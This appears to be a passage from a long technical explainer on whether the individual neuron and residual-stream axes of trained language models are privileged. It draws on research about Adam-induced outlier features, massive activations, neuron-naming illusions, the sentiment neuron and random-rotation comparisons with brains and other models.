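*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from larger models. The paper uses a different kurtosis, which first averages each coordinate's squared activity over many inputs. This kurtosis is 1 if all coordinates are equally active and equals the number of coordinates if one has all the activity. The table shows its average over the layers of a 125-million-parameter model. AdamW is a common variant of Adam. Adam adds a small number, $\epsilon$, to its denominator, and a larger $\epsilon$ makes the step sizes more uniform. The optimiser SOAP runs AdamW in rotated coordinates, which it updates during training.

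| training method | standard transformer | without standard normalisation layers |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, default settings | 25.6 | 3.6 |
| AdamW, no dropout | 46.7 | 7.1 |
| the same, higher learning rate | 61.4 | 12.0 |
| the same, larger $\epsilon$ | 43.6 | 6.0 |
| SOAP, higher learning rate, default $\epsilon$ | 5.1 | 1.2 |

The outliers grew with the learning rate and shrank when the step sizes became more uniform. They nearly disappeared with SOAP, which runs AdamW in rotated coordinates. SOAP also gave slightly better predictions than AdamW, so removing the outliers did not hurt performance. In a separate image classification comparison, where SGD and Adam learned at similar speeds, SGD again produced weaker outliers than Adam.

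The column without normalisation layers is compatible with the 2023 result because the two experiments changed different things. Elhage's team removed only the parts of layer normalisation that depend on the axes, and the outliers stayed. Bobby He's team removed the standard layers entirely, with other changes to keep training stable, and the outliers shrank by up to four orders of magnitude. A normalisation layer that treats all directions alike can't determine which axis gets an outlier, but it can affect how large a coordinate becomes once Adam has favoured it. He's team attributes the extreme outliers in language models to the combination of normalisation layers and Adam-like optimisers.

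Adam also benefits from the original coordinates. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, training with Adam in a randomly rotated weight space was 16% slower for GPT-2 and 96% slower for a small vision transformer. Rotations that mixed only the weights leading into the same neuron didn't hurt training, but rotations that mixed weights across neurons or layers did. A rotation based on the structure of the gradient sped up training, so the original axes are better for Adam than random ones but aren't the best available.

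*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* gives a test that predicts whether an optimiser depends on the axes, based on how it measures the size of an update. Adam's measure corresponds to the largest single entry, which changes under rotation. Muon, a newer optimiser, has a measure that corresponds to the largest factor by which the update matrix can stretch a vector, which rotation leaves unchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models pretrained with Muon. If Adam is the main cause of the outliers, models like these should have weaker ones. They are an imperfect test, because Muon applies to the weight matrices of the hidden layers and developers usually still train the token embeddings with AdamW.

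### What remains unexplained

These experiments show that Adam can favour the axes, but they don't explain why it produces a few very large coordinates. The simplest calculation suggests that Adam should instead favour spreading a feature across many weights. *Dynamics of Hidden Learning Structure* (2026) compares a feature that depends on one weight with the same feature split equally between two. Each of the two weights gets a gradient 0.71 times as large, but Adam still moves each by a full-sized step, so the split feature changes 1.41 times as much. With SGD, both versions change equally. By the same arithmetic, a feature spread evenly over 768 weights would initially change about 28 times as fast under Adam as one that depends on a single weight.

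In the long run, Adam also doesn't favour single axes on simple classification problems. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) recounts a result for data that a straight boundary can separate. Adam finds the widest margin for a given size of the largest weight, while SGD does so for a given length of the weight vector. For a single example with input (2, 1), SGD's solution points along (2, 1) and Adam's along (1, 1), halfway between the two axes.

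He and colleagues made some progress by splitting the change in kurtosis at each step into terms with different powers of the learning rate. The increase came mainly from terms above the first power, which a calculation that assumes small steps would miss. This fits the strong effect of the learning rate, but they say a theory that predicts how outliers grow during training is still needed.

Adam may also not be the only reason the axes of the residual stream are special. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, found a small preference for the original axes in 12 language models, and suggest that the stream may inherit it from the MLP neurons. But $W_{\text{out}}$ can send a neuron's output in any direction, so the preference would carry over only if training also made each neuron write mostly to a few coordinates of the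 stream.

High kurtosis also doesn't show that a feature lies along an axis. Some outlier coordinates are very large on nearly every input, so a large value there gives little information about the particular word.

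## What one highly active neuron shows about direction

The cosine between a layer's activation vector $a$ and the axis $e_i$ of neuron $i$ is the neuron's activation divided by the length of the whole vector:

$$\cos(a,e_i)=\frac{a_i}{|a|}$$

The square of this cosine, $a_i^2/|a|^2$, is the neuron's share of the vector's squared length. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same share to measure how concentrated a vector is in a few coordinates.

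### One neuron at 10

Take an MLP layer with 3,072 neurons, as in GPT-2 small, and suppose that one neuron has the value 10. The angle between the vector and that neuron's axis depends on the root-mean-square size of the other 3,071 values:

| size of the others | length of the vector | cosine | angle | share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.4 | 0.87 | 29° | 76.5% |
| 0.18 | 14.1 | 0.71 | 45° | 50% |
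| 0.5 | 29.5 | 0.34 | 70° | 11.5% |
| 1 | 56.3 | 0.18 | 80° | 3.2% |

If one neuron in a layer of 3,072 has size 10 and the others have size 0.5, the active neuron is 20 times as large as the others and would stand out on a bar chart. But its square is 100, while the squares of the others add up to 768, so the vector's direction depends mostly on the other neurons. For the vector to lie within 45 degrees of the neuron's axis, the neuron must be about 55 times as large as the others, compared with about 17 times in a 300-dimensional word vector.

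A cosine of 0.34 is still far too large to be due to chance. In 3,072 dimensions, the largest coordinate of a random vector is typically 0.07 times the vector's length, and the chance that any coordinate reaches 0.34 times the length is below $10^{-77}$. The activation can therefore be overwhelming evidence that something favours this axis even though the vector is 70 degrees away from it.

Two inputs that both activate the neuron at 10 can have very different vectors. If their other coordinates are unrelated and average zero, the cosine between the two vectors is about equal to the neuron's share of each vector's squared length. When the other coordinates have a magnitude of 0.5, the cosine is about 0.115, which is an angle of about 83 degrees.

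### A feature inside the vector

An activation vector usually represents many features at once, so a feature can lie exactly on an axis even though every vector that contains it points elsewhere. Suppose a feature adds 10 to one neuron's activation and doesn't change the others, which vary by about 0.5 for unrelated reasons. Each vector with the feature is about 70 degrees from that neuron's axis, although the feature's direction is exactly along it.

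To find a feature's own direction, we can average the vectors of many inputs that have the feature, average many that don't, and subtract:

$$\delta=\bar a_{\text{with}}-\bar a_{\text{without}},\qquad \cos(\delta,e_i)=\frac{\delta_i}{|\delta|}$$

The subtraction removes whatever the two groups have in common. It needs a large sample, because chance differences in the other 3,071 neurons add up too. In this example the true angle is 0, but the estimate would be about 51 degrees with 10 inputs in each group, 21 degrees with 100 and 7 degrees with 1,000.

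A neuron can also detect a feature perfectly when the feature's direction is far from the neuron's axis. Suppose the feature adds 10 to one neuron and either 0.5 or −0.5 to each of 1,000 others. The first neuron alone is enough to tell which inputs have the feature. But $\delta$ has length $\sqrt{100+250}=18.7$, so it lies 58 degrees from that neuron's axis. Showing that a neuron detects a feature is therefore not enough to show that the feature's direction is close to the neuron's axis.

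### What a neuron reads and writes

A neuron has two directions in the residual stream, one given by its input weights $r$ and one by its output weights $w$, and neither has to be a coordinate axis. A high activation means that the stream vector $x$ has a large dot product with $r$, which depends on the length of $x$ as well as its direction. If $r$ has length 1 and $x$ has length 50, a dot product of 10 means the angle between them is 78 degrees.

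A neuron's output can reduce the component that activated it. Let the neuron's input weights be $r=(0.6,0.8)$, its output weights $w=(-0.12,-0.16)$, and the stream vector $x=(3,4)$. The dot product $r \cdot x$ is 5, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the neuron adds $5w=(-0.6,-0.8)$. The stream vector becomes $(2.4,3.2)$, which points the same way but is a fifth shorter.

In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026), Oh, Ahn and Yu found that most neurons in the models they trained oppose their input in this way. In three runs of a model with 405 million parameters, 83% of the neurons had output weights more than 90 degrees from the direction that activates them, compared with half before training. When they reassigned output weights to different neurons partway through training, the output weights changed to fit the input weights of their new neurons, while the input weights stayed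 as they were.

In a gated block, a neuron has two sets of input weights, and its activation is

$$\text{activation}=\mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)$$

Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that a strong activation can therefore be negative, and the neuron then subtracts its output weights from the residual stream. A ranking by the largest positive values would miss such activations.

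In all 12 gated models whose weights they compared, the median cosine between $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ was positive in the early layers, where neurons tend to strengthen what they detect, and negative in the last layers. Oh and colleagues, whose main results are for ungated blocks, found that the two vectors pointed in opposing directions through most of the network. Gating may explain the difference.

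Some neurons' output weights don't correspond to any particular word. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) examines "entropy neurons" in GPT-2 small, which have large output weights but little direct effect on which words get higher scores. They write mostly to directions that the output table maps to nearly zero. They act through the final normalisation step, which divides the stream vector by its size, so adding length in one of these directions shrinks all the word scores and makes the prediction less certain.

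### Coordinates that are large for any word

In a few cases one coordinate is so large that the vector points roughly along an axis, but you can learn almost nothing about the word from that axis. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports such values in the residual streams of many models. In LLaMA2-13B they occur only at the first token of a text, in coordinates 2100 and 4743. These coordinates averaged −1,277.5 and −787.8 over 100 texts, while the median size of a coordinate was about 0.4. Ignoring the other coordinates, which are much smaller, the first token's vector is about 32 degrees from the line of axis 2100.

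The model's predictions depend on these two values, but the values hardly change with the text and act as constants. Coordinate 2100 had a standard deviation of 14.6, about 1% of its average. Replacing both values with their averages left the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) at 4.88 on a set of Wikipedia articles, while replacing them with zero raised it to 5,729.

Subtracting the average removes most of such a coordinate if we average over first tokens only. In a text of 4,096 tokens, one value of −1,277.5 shifts the average over all tokens by only 0.3, so subtracting that average barely changes the vector. The average over first tokens is −1,277.5, and subtracting it leaves a typical deviation of 14.6. If the remaining coordinates vary by about 0.7, like the ordinary ones Sun's team listed, coordinate 2100's share of the squared length falls from 72% to about 8%.

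Outlier dimensions, by contrast, are large for many tokens. Sun's team counted 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none coincided with the coordinates of the massive activations. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) reports that one to five "rogue" dimensions account for most of the variation in similarity between a model's vectors, although they do not drive the model's behaviour. Such dimensions can make unrelated words look similar. Suppose two unrelated words have 768-dimensional vectors, each with the value 30 on the same coordinate and random values of about size 1 elsewhere. Their cosine is 900/1,667, or 0.54. If the coordinate is 30 for every word, subtracting the average vector brings the cosine down to about 0. *All Bark and No Bite* recommends standardising, which also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation.

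Massive activations enter and leave the residual stream at specific places. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them through several Llama and Qwen models:

1. One or two early blocks add the extreme values.
2. The middle blocks typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates, so the extremes persist.
3. One or a few late blocks add values of the opposite sign, which cancel them.

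*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, the first token's vector then keeps nearly the same direction across layers and texts. This model doesn't insert a special start token, so the shared direction can't come from a fixed input embedding.

Mao and colleagues found a single coordinate that triggers the massive activations in LLaMA-3.2-1B. In one example, coordinate 894 of the first token's input to the second layer's MLP block was 8.8, and every other coordinate was below 2 in size. When they replaced the input with random numbers, moving the largest number to position 894 produced massive activations in the output, but moving it to position 0 or 1742 did not. If the other 2,047 values in the first token's input had a typical size of 0.5, the input would be 69 degrees from axis 894, so a coordinate can control what a block does even when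 the vector points mostly in other directions.

A gated block multiplies two dot products, so the effect of a very large coordinate grows with its square. For coordinate 894, almost all of this effect passes through one neuron, 1417, whose output weights are concentrated in a few coordinates.

The optimiser may also contribute. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) reproduced the oversized first-token vectors in small transformers trained on an artificial task. When they replaced Adam with SGD, these vectors returned to ordinary size, which fits the evidence that Adam produces outlier coordinates.

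### What the strongest examples leave out

Researchers often name a neuron after the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how such names can mislead in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through BERT and ranked them by the value of single coordinates in its final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, such as "On 15 September 1940". Those from novels described people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

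Two annotators then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was a top ten or a random sample:

| source of the ten sentences | sets | both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| random sentences | 29 | 14% |

On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. The main explanation is that the sentences at the far end of any direction are often neighbours with a common topic, as are the top words on an arbitrary word-vector axis. Each source also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences at the far end differ between sources. The annotators' readiness to see patterns contributed too.

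Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Within one source, 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs showed a steady rise or fall in the word's frequency as the neuron's value increased. Only 1.9% of pairs did so in all four sources, but this would almost never happen by chance. The experiment used the final layer's output, where no coordinate-wise function favours the axes, so MLP neurons could still be better than random directions.

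Testing a neuron on a wider range of inputs often corrects the name researchers gave it. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, describes a "horse racing" neuron that turned out to respond to racing in general when researchers tested it on new sentences they had written. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons which promote one particular next word are less prone to the illusion that a narrow set of inputs can create. For each of these neurons, the examples that activated it most strongly came from at least two parts of a mixed text collection. The study did not examine weaker activations.

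Weaker activations matter because they can come from a polysemantic neuron's minor features, as in the toy networks of 2022.

### Testing for selectivity

Precision and recall describe the whole range of a neuron's activity, given a threshold for what counts as active. Precision is the fraction of active inputs that have the feature, and recall is the fraction of inputs with the feature that activate the neuron. For a rare feature, the two can differ greatly. If one token in 1,000 has the feature, and the neuron is active for 90% of these tokens and 1% of all others, its recall is 90% but its precision is only 8%, so the feature is absent in 11 of every 12 activations.

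BERT's neurons did no better than random directions at producing recognisable patterns, so such a pattern is poor evidence that a neuron's axis is special. A more demanding test is whether the neuron detects a specific feature more accurately than random directions do. If the feature lies entirely on one of 4,096 axes and the remaining variation is equal in all directions, a random direction typically captures 1/64 of the separation between inputs with the feature and inputs without it. Rotating a whole layer makes the same comparison for all its neurons at once.

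Ablation tests whether a network uses a neuron by replacing the neuron's value with a constant. The choice of constant matters. Setting the massive activations in LLaMA2-13B to zero ruined the model, while setting them to their averages had no effect, because they hardly vary and so carry little information about the text. For testing a claim about a feature, the average is usually more informative.

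### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon reviews. An LSTM is a network that reads text in steps and updates a list of numbers at each one. The list in this network had 4,096 numbers. The network's gates multiply each number separately, and the researchers trained it with the Adam optimiser, so both the architecture and the optimiser treated the axes differently from other directions.

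One unit stood out when they used these numbers to classify reviews as positive or negative. On film reviews from IMDB, the distribution of its values had two peaks, one for each sentiment. A threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. They concluded that nearly all of the model's information about sentiment was in this one unit.

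Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested that conclusion by removing the unit from the classifier's input and training the classifier again. The table gives the accuracy on four collections of reviews, two of films in short form (SST and MR), one of products (CR) and one of full-length film reviews (IMDB):

| units available to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
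|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| all except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

The sentiment neuron is almost sufficient for classifying sentiment, but it isn't necessary. Donnelly and Roegiest trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each using 100 randomly chosen units, and most did better than the sentiment neuron alone.

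A rough calculation explains how 100 ordinary units can match a special one. Suppose that each unit's values follow normal distributions with equal spread for positive and negative reviews, and that the units carry independent evidence. Separations then combine like the sides of a right triangle, so 100 equal units together separate the two groups ten times as well as one of them does. To reach 88.52% together, each would need to be right only about 55% of the time on its own. Nobody would pick out such a unit by looking at its activations. (Real units aren't equal, and some single units came close to the sentiment neuron.)

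The direction that best separates positive from negative reviews therefore has a large component along the sentiment neuron's axis, and can also have many small components along other axes. Calculating the angle between this direction and the neuron's axis would take the difference between the average vectors for the two groups, not just the accuracy figures.

Removing a unit from a classifier also doesn't show whether the language model uses it. Radford and colleagues tested this by fixing the unit at 1 or −1 while the model generated text. At 1, the model wrote reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it wrote mostly complaints, with an occasional positive sentence. The unit influences what the model writes, even though other units contain enough information to replace it in a classifier.

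The neuron's final value may not represent the whole review. When Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" to the end of SST reviews, the accuracy of a classifier that used all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, probably because the final values depend heavily on the last words.

Duplicate neurons also occur in transformers. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in GPT-2 medium that respond to the same token, and several that affect predictions for the same feature.

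### A neuron for state capitals

Arora and colleagues ran ablation-like tests on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer that question, the model has to link Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. They traced its answer to 257 MLP neurons, then selected 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

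The most influential neuron in the "say a capital" group was number 8079 in layer 23. Its automatic description is the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. Arora's team multiplied its activation by factors between 0 and 2 and let all the other neurons change in response. This was enough to change the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions.

This is stronger evidence than a list of top examples, because it shows that one axis has a specific effect on the answer. But the "say a capital" group has three other neurons, so the feature probably isn't confined to this axis. The intervention also doesn't measure the angle between the axis and the direction that separates questions about capitals from other questions. All 50 questions ask for a capital, so measuring the neuron's precision requires a much wider range of text.

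## Trained models compared with randomly rotated copies of themselves

Strengthening or weakening neuron 8079 changes Llama's answers about state capitals, but a direction that mixes many neurons might have the same effect. A broader test compares all the axes of a layer with random directions. Researchers record the layer's activations, rotate them at random and repeat each single-axis measurement on the rotated copy. If the original axes score higher, something in the architecture or the training has favoured them.

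### What the rotation changes

Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is positive for plural nouns and negative for singular ones, and the second is positive for animals and negative for furniture. Turning the activations by 45 degrees gives:

| word | neuron 1 | neuron 2 | rotated axis 1 | rotated axis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| cat | −1 | 1 | −1.41 | 0 |
| tables | 1 | −1 | 1.41 | 0 |
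| table | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |

The rotation doesn't change any distances, and a linear classifier recognises plurals perfectly before and after it because it can weight both columns. But the rotation does change how well a single column tracks plurals. Neuron 1 has a correlation of 1 with being plural, while each rotated axis has a correlation of 0.71 in absolute value. If the two properties had started out on the diagonals, the same rotation would have raised the correlation from 0.71 to 1.

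With more dimensions, the best rotated axis can have a correlation far below 0.71. If the activations vary equally in all 768 directions and a property lies exactly along one of them, the best of 768 randomly rotated axes typically has a correlation of 0.12 with it. If the activations vary equally in only 25 dimensions, the best correlation is typically 0.61, because 768 random mixtures of 25 components usually include a fairly close match. Rotated axes can therefore match a property well in a layer with a low effective dimension, even if the original axes are special.

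Outlier coordinates can distort the comparison in the opposite direction. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and the other 767 have a standard deviation of 1. After a random rotation, the outlier contributes about 93% of the variance on a typical axis, so most of the rotated axes carry nearly the same information. The original axes would then score better because the outlier affects only one of them. Scaling every coordinate to the same standard deviation before rotating avoids this.

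### Image networks and the brain

The first tests, on image networks, had opposite results. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that single neurons did not seem more interpretable than random combinations of neurons, according to the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. In 2017 David Bau's team at MIT found that rotating a layer reduced the number of units that matched a recognisable concept. The team checked which units responded to which concepts using images of objects, scenes and textures labelled down to the pixel (Quartz, *MIT researchers can now track AI’s decisions back to single neurons*).

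The difference in methods probably explains much of the disagreement. Szegedy's team looked at the images that most strongly activated each neuron or random direction. Such images usually resemble one another whatever the direction. Similarly, annotators in the BERT experiment found patterns in the top sentences for random directions as often as for neurons. Bau's team checked each unit against labels covering many images, so a unit had to match a concept more closely to count as detecting it.

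Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, tested whether the same axes recur in different systems, without using concept labels. They found consistent axes between individual brains, between networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. With these axes, fewer neurons had to be active, later stages needed less wiring, and the representations generalised better under biologically realistic constraints.

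Srivastava and colleagues point out that artificial networks develop class-selective neurons even though the classes don't matter to the networks. The brain's selective responses to faces, places and food may therefore not be due to their importance to humans.

Most standard measures of similarity between a network and a brain use only the distances between responses or their linear structure, so rotating the responses doesn't change the scores. Khosla's team found that their axis-sensitive measures could distinguish between models that the standard measures rated about equally.

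### Twelve language models

De Varda and colleagues used a version of Khosla's test for language models to find the small preference for the original axes that they reported in November 2026. They tested 12 models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, from six families: GPT-2, LLaMA-3.2, Gemma-3, Qwen-3, Pythia and Mamba. Mamba replaces attention with a state that it updates token by token, so it is not a transformer.

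To compare two models, they proceeded as follows:

1. They gave both models the same 627 sentences and recorded the residual stream after each block, averaged over the tokens of each sentence. Each coordinate, or unit, then has a response profile of 627 numbers.
2. On 60% of the sentences, they matched every unit of the target model with the unit of the source model that had the most similar profile. Similarity here is the absolute correlation, so a unit can match one with the opposite sign.
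3. On another 20% of the sentences, they computed the correlation of each matched pair and averaged over all target units. (The remaining 20% served for tuning the best rotation.)
4. They repeated this after rotating the source model, using 10 random rotations and ten steps from a slight turn to a full one.

If $X_i$ and $Y_j$ are the profiles of the source and target units, the score is

$$s=\frac{1}{d_Y}\sum_{j}\rho\big(\sigma_jX_{m(j)},\,Y_j\big),\qquad m(j)=\arg\max_i\,|\rho(X_i,Y_j)|$$

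where $d_Y$ is the number of target units, $\rho$ is the correlation and $\sigma_j$ is the sign of the match. The choice of $m(j)$ and $\sigma_j$ uses only the training sentences, and the average uses only the test sentences. This separation is essential. With 376 training sentences and 768 candidates, the best match between completely unrelated units would still typically have a correlation of about 0.17 on the training sentences. On new sentences it would average zero.

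De Varda's team also left out the first token of each sentence and any final punctuation mark or special token, because the oversized activations of these tokens had inflated the results. They standardised every coordinate to reduce the influence of outliers.

Pythia 160M was compared with the 11 other models and with a second Pythia 160M trained from a different random seed. The average score was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The score was higher on the original axes for all 12 pairs, by an average of 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). The two Pythia models had the highest score, 0.30, but it fell by about as much after rotation as the other pairs' scores did. Sharing an architecture therefore made the models more similar overall but didn't noticeably increase the advantage of the original axes.

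Of the 0.27 agreement between single units, 0.25 remains after a random rotation, so most of it comes from the shape of the cloud of activations. The original axes add a small amount, but do so very consistently at all four depths examined.

### Brain scans and linguistic properties

De Varda's team applied the same procedure to brain scans of people reading the 627 sentences, in two experiments of 384 and 243. They kept the most reliable locations (voxels) in each person's language network and matched each one with a single unit of the model. Because neighbouring sentences came from the same passage, the team held out whole passages for testing. Rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other, and the correlation fell for all 12 models in both.

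These correlations are low partly because the scans are noisy. The selected voxels' responses in one session correlated with their responses in another at only 0.089 and 0.131 on average. With about three sessions per sentence, even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.5. The brain result from the smaller experiment also depends on the method. The difference became marginal when the team required matches to have the same sign, as Khosla's procedure does. The team attributes this to the late layers of the largest GPT-2, where all units share a strong component with the same sign.

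The third kind of target was a property of words or sentences. The team used five sets:

- **Word endings.** 998 pairs of made-up words, one with a correct ending and one with an incorrect ending.
- **Grammar.** 12,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, covering 12 kinds of rule.
- **Categories.** 551 pairs such as "Consider caterpillars, and other insects" and the same phrase with "gems".
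- **The senses.** Ratings of how strongly people perceive a word's meaning by sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and bodily sensation.
- **Emotion.** Ratings of 13,372 words for pleasantness, strength of emotion and control, the three scales that Osgood's team used in 1957.

Each property's score is its correlation with the single best unit. The last column of the table shows the score after the best rotation the team found.

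| property | gain of original axes over random ones | models with a gain | best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| categories | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| the senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| emotion | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

Among grammar rules, the gain seemed larger for those about word forms, such as irregular participles and agreement, than for purely structural ones, such as which noun a pronoun can refer to.

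The comparisons with other models and with brains test whether an axis recurs in other systems, while the comparisons with word and sentence properties test whether it corresponds to something we can name. An axis can recur without corresponding to anything we can name, because two models could contain the same unit that responds to five unrelated things. De Varda's team makes the related point that a unit is special if it is more informative about a target than a random direction is, even if it has no single meaning.

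### How far the original axes are from the best ones

To find the best rotation, de Varda's team started from the original axes and adjusted the rotation by gradient descent to raise the matching score. The result was better than the original axes for every model and every target. For the brain data, using every language-responsive voxel, the average scores were:

| | random rotation | original axes | best rotation |
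|---|---|---|---|
| 384 sentences | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| 243 sentences | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.067 |

Here the original axes are about a third of the way from a random rotation to the best one. For other models and for linguistic properties, they fall much further short of the best rotation. The team calls the axes "partially canonical" because rotating them randomly loses information that single units carry, but a different rotation would align single units with the targets much better.

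For any one linguistic property, only one axis of the rotated layer matters, so searching for the best rotation amounts to searching for the best single direction, much as DensRay does for labelled words. The last column of the linguistic table therefore shows how well a single direction can capture these properties. The original units score much lower, which shows that each property is spread over many coordinates.

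De Varda's team also looked for a single rotation that would suit all 16 sets of linguistic data, counting each of the 12 grammar rules as a separate set. It scored within 0.015 of the separate rotations on every kind of property, so the best rotations do not score higher only because they can change for each task. This does not mean that the layer has one natural set of meaningful axes. The 16 sets contain only 23 quantities to predict, and any layer with hundreds of coordinates can give each quantity its own axis if their directions are roughly at right angles.

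In image and sound networks, and in the sensory regions of the brain, the original axes are much closer to the best rotation than they are in language models. De Varda's team suggests that language may require each unit to serve more purposes, since one vector has to represent word forms, grammar, meaning and topic. The kind of layer could also matter, since convolutional networks apply a function such as ReLU to each layer's output. But some of the vision transformers that Robinson and Bonner tested were strongly aligned with their original axes without applying such a function to their layers' outputs.

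### Fewer units to read, and slow growth in training

De Varda's team also tested how many units it takes to read a property from the residual stream. They trained a linear readout for each property, with one weight per unit, and measured the kurtosis of the weights, which is high when a few weights are much larger than the rest. In every model, the weights were more concentrated on the original axes than on randomly rotated ones.

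A readout that uses few units could reduce interference, because changes to the other units would hardly affect it. De Varda's team did not test this. They also fitted the readouts themselves, so the model's own later layers may read the same properties from many more units.

To find out when the preference develops, they used saved checkpoints from ten Pythia models, two with different seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Before training, the difference between the original and rotated scores averaged 0.003 and was not statistically significant. By the end of training it averaged 0.014, ranging from 0.009 to 0.017 across sizes. The axes of the residual stream are therefore not measurably special before training, and training makes them so. One possible explanation is that Adam uses a separate step size for each weight.

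Most of the increase in preference for the original axes came after step 30,000 of 143,000, or about 60 billion tokens, and it continued until the last checkpoint. Pythia's vocabulary embeddings, by contrast, had reached most of their agreement with human similarity ratings early in training. The preference grew even as the matching scores themselves moved up and down. In all but the smallest model, scores on both the original and the rotated axes peaked between steps 500 and 2,000, fell and then partly recovered. In the two largest models, a measure based only on distances between sentences rose throughout. It showed the overall geometry becoming more similar, but would not have shown that single units were becoming harder to match.

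### Two seeds with perpendicular frames

The two runs that Oskin compared seem to contradict a shared preference for particular axes, since their concept directions were about 90 degrees apart.

That paper uses "axis" differently, to mean the read-out direction, which the output table uses to score the token the model is about to predict. Content is "off-axis" if it is perpendicular to the read-out directions, so it has no direct effect on the prediction. A vector could lie exactly on coordinate axis 17 and still be off-axis in this sense.

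Rotating one model to match the other's output table explained 81% of the variation in that table. After this rotation, the average angle between the two models' concept directions was 89.7 degrees, compared with 91.4 for random orientations. Repeating the measurement within a single model gave about 20 degrees, so measurement error can't account for the 89.7-degree angle between models.

Both results can be true because the two methods align the models differently. Suppose that coordinate 17 responds to plural nouns in model A and coordinate 203 does so in model B. De Varda's procedure pairs these units because their response profiles match, regardless of their positions in the list. Oskin's procedure applies a single rotation, determined only by the output tables, to the whole of model B. This rotation may not turn axis 203 onto axis 17, so the two directions for "plural" may end up perpendicular.

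The preference de Varda's team measured is also small. A cosine of 0.02 corresponds to an angle of 88.9 degrees, which is hard to distinguish from 90 when random orientations gave 91.4. The cosine isn't directly comparable to Oskin's angles, but a shared tendency of about that size could easily go unnoticed in them.

Oskin also tested whether the choice of axes matters for performance by building a fixed rotation into the middle of the network before training. Across 25 runs with 13 different rotations, scores on two language benchmarks stayed close to those of ordinary models. Some rotations were dense and mixed all 768 coordinates, while others were sparse and only swapped pairs of coordinates and flipped a sign, so every axis still mapped onto an axis.

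All nine runs with sparse rotations succeeded, compared with seven of eight with dense ones. The dense runs also had sudden spikes in prediction error during training. One reason may be that the network's normalisation layers have a separate scale for each coordinate. These scales mostly still work when a sparse rotation swaps coordinates, but not when a dense one mixes them. When Oskin tried to undo each kind of rotation with a separate scale and shift per coordinate, the relative error was 0.05 for the sparse kind and 0.34 for the dense kind. One failed run means little, but the other results are compatible with the axes being slightly special and the network being able to learn to work without them.

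### Circuits made of MLP neurons

The evidence for the axes is stronger in MLP blocks, where the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately.

Arora and colleagues measured this by searching for circuits, sets of units that account for a particular behaviour. Their test used sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", after which the verb must agree with "athlete" and not with "managers". Let $m$ be the model's preference for the correct verb form over the incorrect one. For a circuit $C$, they computed

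$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the preference of the whole model, $m(C)$ is the preference when only the circuit works normally and every other unit is fixed at its average, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference when all units are fixed. If these are 4, 3.8 and 0, the faithfulness is 0.95. They also did the reverse, fixing the circuit's units and leaving everything else alone. If the circuit is complete, almost no preference should remain.

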